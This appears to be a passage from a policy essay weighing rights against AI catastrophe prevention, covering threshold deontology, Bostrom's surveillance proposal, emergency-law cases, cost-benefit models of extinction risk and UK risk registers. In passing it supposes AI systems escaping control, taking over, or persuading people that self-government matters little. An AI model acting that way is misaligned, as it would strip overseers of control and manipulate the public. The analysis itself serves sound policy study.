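Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they think enough good can outweigh any right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses a well-known case against this view, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and sharing out his organs. Nearly everyone condemns the killing. Consequentialists can reply that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons behaved like this, so respecting rights usually has better results. But rights then depend on those results, and respecting them might not have better results when human extinction is at stake. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. This would seem to justify killing seven innocent people to reduce the risk by that much, even though nobody could verify so small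 a reduction.

Absolutists think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) gives the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally forbidden intentionally killing an innocent person in any circumstances. Critics ask why, if violating rights is so bad, it would be wrong to violate one person's right when doing so would prevent two similar violations. Absolutists can answer that each person is responsible for their own conduct and may not kill someone to stop others from killing more. That answer suits a private citizen better than a government, which also has a duty to protect the people it would be leaving to die. It is also very hard to accept that nobody may kill one person even to save everyone else.

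Threshold deontology says that rights hold against ordinary gains but give way when respecting them would lead to a bad enough outcome. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, sets out the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's charge that such thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Suppose the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 10,000 lives. Torture is then forbidden to save 9,999 people but allowed to save 10,000, even though saving one person alone could never justify it.

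Many sensible rules have cutoffs like this. A country needs to set its voting age somewhere, even though people's judgment doesn't mature overnight when they turn 18. This is a good answer to the complaint about the exact number, but it doesn't explain why numbers should start to matter at all in a theory that gives them no weight up to 9,999.

The threshold also has to account for probability. If only the size of the possible harm counts, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would override every right. If the harm has to be almost certain, governments could do very little to prevent it. A workable threshold probably requires both a very large harm and good evidence that it is coming.

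### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how that evidence might come too late. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and cooperation. At present, police cannot reliably stop every individual, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. Some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of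 more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy a different city and police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed.

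States would therefore have to watch almost everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks. AI software checks the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

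Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. A consequentialist would probably accept this to save thousands of cities. An absolutist, who thinks the state must never knowingly imprison innocent people, would have to oppose the arrests even if the cities were destroyed as a result, and absolutism looks worst in cases like this. A threshold deontologist could support the arrests once the danger was clear.

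But a threshold deontologist may not be able to wait for proof. Bostrom points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, while there might be only days or hours of warning. Governments would have to build it before the hypothesis was proven, and justify limiting everyone's privacy by the threat of a weapon that nobody had invented yet.

### How the safeguard could cause a permanent loss of freedom

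A government that can use a surveillance system to stop every attacker can also use it to stop every opponent. If one government ran such a system worldwide, that government would face no threat from revolt or foreign enemies, and lock-in would become much more likely.

Bostrom acknowledges this danger. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Even a system that governments built but left switched off would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler might switch it on.

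Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, which weakens the case for surveillance. Suppose universal surveillance cut the chance of such a disaster this century from 20% to 2% but added a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. It would prevent more disasters than it caused, but it could still do more harm than good, because permanent tyranny, unlike the disasters it prevented, would leave no chance of recovery. The case for surveillance is much stronger if the new technology would kill everyone. Bostrom also defines that version of the hypothesis, but mostly discusses the one that includes recoverable disasters.

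Bostrom suggests designing the surveillance system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. This would help as long as the bodies stayed independent, but a would-be dictator would have a strong reason to take control of them first. Bostrom also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. He reaches no overall verdict on whether governments should build such a system, and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories.

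### Suspending rights in an emergency

European human rights law has its own threshold for emergencies. Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can derogate, which means that it suspends some of its duties under the Convention. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists three conditions:

1. A war or other public emergency threatens "the life of the nation".
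2. The state's measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
3. The measures are consistent with the state's other duties under international law.

Under Article 15, states can never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective punishment. Nor can they suspend the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. Article 15 therefore treats a few rights as absolute and applies something like a threshold to the rest. A state might not need to suspend the rights to privacy or free expression in order to limit them, because these rights already allow proportionate limits.

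The emergency must be actual or imminent, but a state may act before disaster strikes. The Court usually defers to national governments on whether an emergency exists, but in 2021 it found that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation.

The Court has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted for years. A dangerous AI capability may remain available for as long as people know how to build it, so an emergency power against it could become permanent even if no government planned that.

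### Belmarsh and the life of a nation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if it could not deport them, for instance because they might be tortured abroad. To do this, the government derogated from the right to liberty, a step no other European state had found necessary. It held most of the suspects in Belmarsh prison. Nine suspects challenged the law, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided their case in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004).

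The judges accepted by eight to one that there was an emergency, according to *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights' later judgment on the same detentions. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, thought ministers were better placed than judges to predict what terrorists might do and were right to err on the side of safety.

The government still lost. Lord Nicholls pointed out that some British citizens posed a similar threat and the government had dealt with them without indefinite detention, so it was hard to see why it had to lock up foreigners. The court quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power disproportionate and discriminatory. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights also found that the detentions breached the right to liberty, as Law and Pluralism's *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* summarises.

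Lord Hoffmann was the one judge who denied that there was an emergency. He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He accepted that terrorists might kill many people in Britain, but argued that the life of a nation includes more than the lives of its people, because its institutions and values last for generations. In his view, the Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had threatened the nation's life because they would have destroyed its system of government, and al-Qaeda could not do that.

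If Lord Hoffmann was right, an AI takeover would threaten the life of a nation even if nobody died, while an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands might not. Universal surveillance could itself be such a threat. He was alone in his view of the emergency, but the European Court's usual test also depends on more than deaths, because the crisis must threaten the organised life of the community.

A court would probably accept that there was an emergency if a government had credible evidence that a group was using AI to make a pathogen. A forecast that superintelligence might arrive within ten years would be much weaker grounds. Lord Bingham cited the Siracusa Principles, guidelines that legal scholars wrote for the equivalent clause in the UN's civil rights covenant. They rule out emergency measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger", such as a surveillance system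 built to guard against a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

### The hijacked airliner

German judges faced a starker choice, between the lives of some innocent people and the lives of others. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's headquarters in Frankfurt. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. Parliament later passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people.

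The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the law. The court heard a complaint from six people who often flew, even though they were not on a hijacked plane. It held that shooting down innocent passengers to save others would treat them as "mere objects" and violate their human dignity. It rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains. The government's duty to protect people on the ground did not justify the law either, since the government may use only constitutional means to fulfil that duty.

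The claim about treating people as objects is open to question. In the transplant case, the surgeon needs the healthy patient's organs, so he uses the patient to save the others. The air force does not need the passengers, because shooting down the plane would save just as many people if they were not on board. The two cases therefore differ on the account of "using" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

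The judges' point about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Organisations representing pilots and cabin crew told them that a minister would have to decide within minutes, on little more than suspicion. Someone deciding whether to cut a city's power to stop an escaped AI system, knowing that hospital patients would die, might have even less evidence.

The ruling is not entirely absolutist. The Federal Constitutional Court found that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they could save themselves by giving up their plan. It also left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives to prevent an attack aimed at destroying society and its free legal order. The hijackings covered by the law did not threaten destruction on that scale, but an AI takeover might.

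### Identity checks and mass monitoring

Most proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe would not kill or imprison anyone, so the ordinary proportionality test matters more than emergency powers. Bostrom proposes stricter rules requiring biotechnology suppliers to verify their customers' identities. A government could extend such a rule to AI models that can help design pathogens. The table compares this rule with a law requiring AI companies to scan every user's conversations for signs of a planned attack.

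| Step in the test | Identity checks for dangerous capabilities | Scanning every user's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal basis | The law can list the capabilities | "Signs of a planned attack" is hard to define |
| Legitimate aim | Preventing mass killing | Preventing mass killing |
| Necessity | Strong case while only a few suppliers have the capability | Weak case if identity checks or refusing dangerous requests would work |
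| Fair balance | A small loss of privacy for a few researchers | A large loss of privacy for millions of people, almost all innocent |

Scanning would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Software that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. The police would have to investigate roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Other users might stop asking about illness, politics or religion. A careful attacker could avoid the scan by using a model that runs on a private computer.

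Identity checks have weaknesses too. A trusted scientist could be the attacker, and independent researchers might struggle to prove they had a good reason for access. A rule that excluded foreigners but trusted every citizen would repeat the mistake in the Belmarsh case. Requiring companies to report very large training runs would affect privacy even less, because the reports need not reveal anything about users, but it would not stop someone from misusing a finished model.

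Identity checks are useful only while a few suppliers control the dangerous capability. If a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, identity checks could not stop anyone from making one. If a model that could design a pandemic pathogen were free to download, identity checks would no longer be a milder alternative to mass monitoring, and judges might find monitoring easier to justify. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to support narrow controls early.

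Any such law should also be easy to end. An essay in New Humanist argues that fear of superintelligence could push democracies towards emergency powers, and that AI laws should be limited and reversible. It notes that the EU AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date. The British detention law had one, and the power would have lapsed in November 2006 without renewal. An expiry date works well for an identity check, because a supplier can stop asking for documents. It is less reliable for mass surveillance, because the government that must let the system lapse can use it against people who demand its end.

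## How a small chance of catastrophe can be weighed against frequent harm

Courts can use the proportionality test to establish that identity checks limit rights less than mass monitoring does, but the test doesn't help a finance minister decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe that may never happen, when the same money could make roads safer or treat cancer. Governments often make such choices with cost-benefit analysis, which works well for frequent harms, but its results are much less certain for rare and enormous ones.

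### Putting a price on a small risk

Officials who use cost-benefit analysis express a policy's expected gains and losses in money and favor the policy if the gains are larger. To include deaths, they need a price for reducing the risk of dying. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe how US agencies find one. Researchers ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or measure how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. It is based on small changes in risk, so it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $13 million.

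The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, so $13 million is a reasonable round number after several years of inflation. Suppose a country of 340 million people, about as many as the United States has, could cut its risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000:

340 million × 0.0001 = 34,000 expected lives saved

34,000 × $13 million = $442 billion

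About 41,000 people a year die on American roads, according to figures that Shulman and Thornley cite. By this method, the cut in extinction risk is worth about as much as preventing ten months of these deaths.

A transport department can measure the effect of a lower speed limit by counting deaths before and after the change, but there is no similar way to count the extinctions a policy has prevented. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that a programme removes one hundredth of the extinction risk, whatever that risk is.

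| Risk of extinction without the programme | Cut in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 340,000 | $4.42 trillion |
| 1% | 0.01 | 34,000 | $442 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 3,400 | $44.2 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 340 | $4.42 billion |

At $50 billion, the programme is a bargain if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, but slightly too expensive if the risk is 0.1%. AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

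### A case that counts only people alive today

Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, often point to the enormous number of people who will never live if humanity dies out. Shulman and Thornley think this argument proves too much. If that loss outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today already justify far more spending than governments now approve. Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

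1. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. A package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.
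3. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion even at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth about $517 billion counting only the benefits to them. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, the official value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over twenty times the cost.

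The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds like this one and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This estimate is plausible, but it is a judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

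The AI part of the package is easier to justify because it is cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes toward preventing pandemics. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion would be well spent if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

They also argue that spending beyond this level would reduce existential risk only a little more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects over 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance and removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Monitoring wastewater then halves the second chance but removes only 0.25 points, because there is less risk left to remove. AI could be different if alignment takes long, expensive research before the risk falls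 at all.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied the same reasoning to AI alone. According to Gilson (2026), his two worst cases are an AI-designed virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mainly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI brings a 1% risk of death and a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the risk. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000.

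Money may not remove the risk, however, so Jones's model also has to assume how well spending works. His baseline assumptions are:

- Without precautions, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now.
- Precautions can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The risk that remains is then:

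remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

Society should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. In the baseline, that point comes at 15.8% of GDP a year, which is over $4 trillion for the United States. Over ten years, this spending adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Halving the initial risk reduces the best share to 8.3%. If precautions can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. Giving weight to future people equal in number to those alive today raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the price of a life. On average, the best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third.

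Optimal spending in the model is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, where the initial risk is 1%, the first dollar buys about $3 worth. If the initial risk is 0.1%, it buys only about 30 cents' worth, so optimal spending falls to zero.

The model therefore can't settle a dispute between people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 0.1%. The assumption about effectiveness has even less evidence, because no country has spent 1% of its GDP on AI safety, let alone 15.8%. The results are better evidence that governments spend too little than of how much they should spend. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world spent less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk when they wrote, whereas 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion.

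### When nobody can supply a probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty from risk, where people can work out the odds. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be persuaded to name the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. Estimates of the chance that AI will permanently end self-government may be little more useful.

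Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can license an AI project or ban it. The worst result of a licence is extinction, and the worst result of a ban is that people miss out on new medicines. Maximin favours the ban, whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in ten billion. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits this approach, because it poses a more than trivial risk that regulators cannot fully quantify.

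In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows four exceptions, but in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend preventing the worst outcome. Maximin therefore matters mostly when regulators cannot assign probabilities, or when very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. Even then, a precaution might cost too much. The rule also doesn't help if both options could end in extinction, for example because a ban lets a more reckless country build the system first.

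Strong versions of the precautionary principle require anyone whose activity creates a possible risk to prove that the activity is safe. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this requirement forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator who blocks an AI system that detects cancer early also puts people at risk.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommends a narrower alternative, which is to take special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And some dangers involve uncertainty in Knight's sense. These are good reasons for a government to do more than it otherwise would, but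 they don't determine how much more.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests that when a harm is irreversible but poorly understood, regulators buy an "option" by paying now for the ability to prevent it later. Suppose that halting a type of AI would cost $300 billion in lost benefits, and there is a 10% chance that evidence will soon show it to be dangerous. For $10 billion, the government can set up monitoring and the means to shut the systems down. This option's expected cost is $40 billion ($10 billion plus 10% of $300 billion), compared with $300 billion for halting at once. But the option is worthless if the first clear evidence of danger is a successful AI takeover.

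### Extreme tails

Having some data does not solve the problem either, because data are least informative about the most extreme outcomes. Scientists have to use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, explains that allowing for errors in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than an ordinary bell curve implies. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

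Suppose each grade of disaster is ten times worse than the one before. If each grade is 100 times less likely, the grades add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected loss. The total barely changes after the first few, so an analyst can ignore the rest. But if each grade is only five times less likely, the grades add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total depends on where the analyst stops. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that, under fairly general conditions, expected losses from a catastrophe with no known upper limit grow without limit, as in the second case.

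Weitzman has to limit the size of the losses he counts, so he uses something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the analysis has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, losses of up to 99.9%. Nobody knows the right figure, and Weitzman admits that he doesn't know how much extra caution his theorem justifies. He rejects the common practice of treating very small probabilities as zero, because any cutoff is arbitrary. He listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers comparable to climate change, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more serious. AI takeover fits his conditions fairly well, since there is little past experience of it and no obvious limit to the damage.

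In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a draft reply, Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that thought this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how unlikely it was to hit. Nordhaus finds it more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the theorem covers losses but not policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect what a government does.

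Nordhaus suggests testing whether a policy changes when the analysis includes rarer catastrophes. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. Officials can repeat the analysis for earthquakes that are ten times rarer, then a hundred times rarer. If the recommended distance hardly changes, they can rely on it. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the result depends on the extreme cases and there is no best distance. A regulator could test a rule for AI laboratories in the same way.

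| Approach | Gives usable advice when | Gives little help when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | The answer stays the same across all plausible probabilities | A plausible change in the probability reverses the answer |
| Maximin | One option has a much better worst case and costs little | Every option could end in disaster, or safety is very expensive |
| Catastrophic harm principle | Politicians are postponing affordable precautions | Officials need to know how much to spend |
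| Buying an option | Evidence will arrive before the harm does | The harm could be sudden |
| Repeating the analysis for rarer events | The recommendation settles down | The recommendation keeps changing |

### Objections to the calculations

Expected value can let tiny probabilities dominate every decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If the future could contain 10 quadrillion people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 expected lives. A government that maximized expected value would have to prefer that chance to certainly saving 9,000 people from a flood. Ignoring all very small probabilities is a poor solution, because a thousand projects that each carry a one-in-a-million risk create a total risk of about one in a thousand. A better solution is to count only people alive today. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all 8 billion of them is worth 0.008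 expected lives, or about $104,000 at $13 million per life, so it no longer outweighs everything else. But this approach gives no weight to the loss of humanity's future.

Discounting has the opposite effect and can make a distant catastrophe look trivial. Agencies discount future benefits because money could earn a return in the meantime and because people prefer benefits sooner. US agencies have used rates of 2% to 7% a year. If the $442 billion benefit arrived in 100 years, it would be worth about $61 billion today at 2%, $23 billion at 3% and only $0.5 billion at 7%. A return on investment is a good reason to discount money, but it doesn't show that a death matters less because it happens later. The rate matters much less if the danger is close, since even 7% only halves the value of a benefit ten years away.

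Thorstad has also argued that common estimates overstate the value of reducing existential risk. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average only to five, because later dangers would probably destroy humanity anyway. So the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the harder it is for them to claim that surviving this century has astronomical value.

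The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing this century's 20% risk would gain about 200 centuries on average. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a fall. His argument weakens the case based on distant generations, but it has little effect on Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts people who would die within the decade.

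Caution can also lead to deaths. If AI could prevent 100,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost by waiting. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept for the benefits of advanced AI. If doubling a person's consumption is equally valuable however rich they already are, the answer is as high as 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the answer falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable would rather live longer than consume more. But it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer.

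Jones reasons that death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad for the person who dies, so only the total risk of death matters. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about their own survival, but it leaves out Parfit's point about extinction, since cancer leaves other people to carry on. The comparison also makes caution look worse than it is if waiting would only postpone the cures.

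### What the prices leave out

In the bloodless takeover described earlier, the future lost 77% of its expected value. A standard cost-benefit analysis would record no deaths or property damage, and might record a gain if the new rulers' AI systems made the economy grow faster. A better estimate of the takeover's probability would not correct this error, because the analysis leaves out the kind of value that was lost.

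Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out who bears the harm. Suppose fraud-detection software saves each of a country's 17 million residents €10 in tax but wrongly costs 26,000 families €5,000 each. The total gain is €170 million and the total loss is €130 million, so the software passes the test. The result would be the same if all the families belonged to one minority.

One way to include values in the comparison is to count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, an approach Shulman and Thornley support. The US Department of Justice has similarly considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If every American would give $5 a year towards refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. If 340 million people would each pay $500 to lower the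 chance of permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, the reduction would be worth $170 billion.

This at least gives self-government a value above zero. But rich people can pay more than poor people, and those who would be born under the dictatorship cannot answer a survey. A persuasive AI system could also lower the amount people would pay by convincing them that self-government doesn't matter much.

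Analysts can partly correct the unfairness by giving more weight to losses that fall on badly off people. If the wronged families' losses counted double, the fraud software would fail the test, with a loss of €260 million against a gain of €170 million. But it would pass again if it saved each resident €20, so the families would still have no firm protection.

Treating rights as constraints gives them that protection. The government first rules out any policy that violates certain rights, then uses cost-benefit analysis to choose among the rest. But almost every policy has some chance of violating someone's rights, so the government needs a threshold, which introduces the same arbitrariness as threshold deontology.

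Analysts can also report deaths, financial losses and damage to political institutions on separate scales, as some national risk assessments do. A loss of self-government then appears in the results even if nobody dies. Separate scales do not determine how many lives a loss of liberty is worth, so elected officials have to make that judgement openly.

Using constraints and separate scales together seems better than relying on a single sum. Suppose scanning every chatbot user's conversations would cut the risk of extinction by 0.012 percentage points, while identity checks would cut it by 0.010 points at the same cost. In a country of 340 million, cost-benefit analysis favours scanning by 6,800 expected lives, or about $88 billion, because it puts no price on privacy. A separate scale for privacy would show the loss, and a constraint against mass monitoring would rule scanning out. A government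 that chose identity checks should be prepared to defend giving up the $88 billion benefit to keep that constraint.

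## How national risk assessments rank AI

The UK government compares dangers as different as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The 2026 edition lists 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. AI has no entry of its own, although it could make several of these worse.

### From a scenario to a square on a grid

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) set out how officials score a risk:

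1. The department responsible for the subject writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that it finds plausible once it has excluded highly unlikely extremes.
2. It estimates the chance of that scenario within two years if the danger is malicious, or five years if it is not. The score runs from 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (over 25%).
3. It scores the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials look at human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment, and the most severe consequences drive the result.
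4. Outside experts challenge the scores, and the risk takes its place on a grid of likelihood against impact.

One of the new entries for 2026 is a cyberattack on a water company. An attacker installs destructive malware in the company's control systems, and staff can no longer monitor or control the equipment. Many people lose their water supply, and recovery takes several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5–25%, which is a score of 4. The expected harm is up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which is a moderate impact with a score of 3. A new pandemic has the same likelihood score but an impact score of 5.

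According to an internal document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials require a worst case for every risk so that they don't compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another. They are also told to base each scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, which is hard to do for an AI system that escapes control, though easy for floods.

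### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are separate events that call for an emergency response. British officials treat AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous pressure that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) uses a different method to assess 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and resistance to antibiotics.

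In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department kept its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control, but he gave no scores from it.

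This classification spares officials from inventing a probability for something they can't estimate, and it suits harms that build up slowly. Departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI affect each acute risk they are responsible for, so AI can raise the score for a cyberattack.

But without a place on the risk grid, AI is hard to compare with a pandemic or a power cut. Hospitals, power companies and local councils also have no published worst case for AI to plan for. If AI agents disabled hospital networks in several cities, the register's entries on cyberattacks would help with the immediate damage, but they might help less if the agents kept adapting and their developer couldn't switch them off.

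Officials treat climate change as a chronic risk, but the register separately scores heatwaves and floods, which climate change makes worse. They could likewise keep AI as a chronic risk and add a scored emergency in which AI agents escape control.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The government published the new register on 14 July 2026, before the public knew about the Hugging Face intrusion. It added seven risks, several of them cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links the new cyber risks to the spread of more sophisticated AI.

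In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that ordinary security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI's capabilities grew faster than the means of controlling it. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents.

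In October, ministers promised to consider loss of control in the rules that accompany a cyber security bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says a major incident with AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

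By 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, whose staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could outpace people's ability to control it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

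None of these announcements added AI to the register, the government's main list of emergencies, even though the government is preparing for a sudden AI emergency. The government could add one quickly because it no longer reassesses risks on fixed dates.

### What a risk matrix hides

Even if officials did score AI, the score might not reveal much. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that grids like this can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

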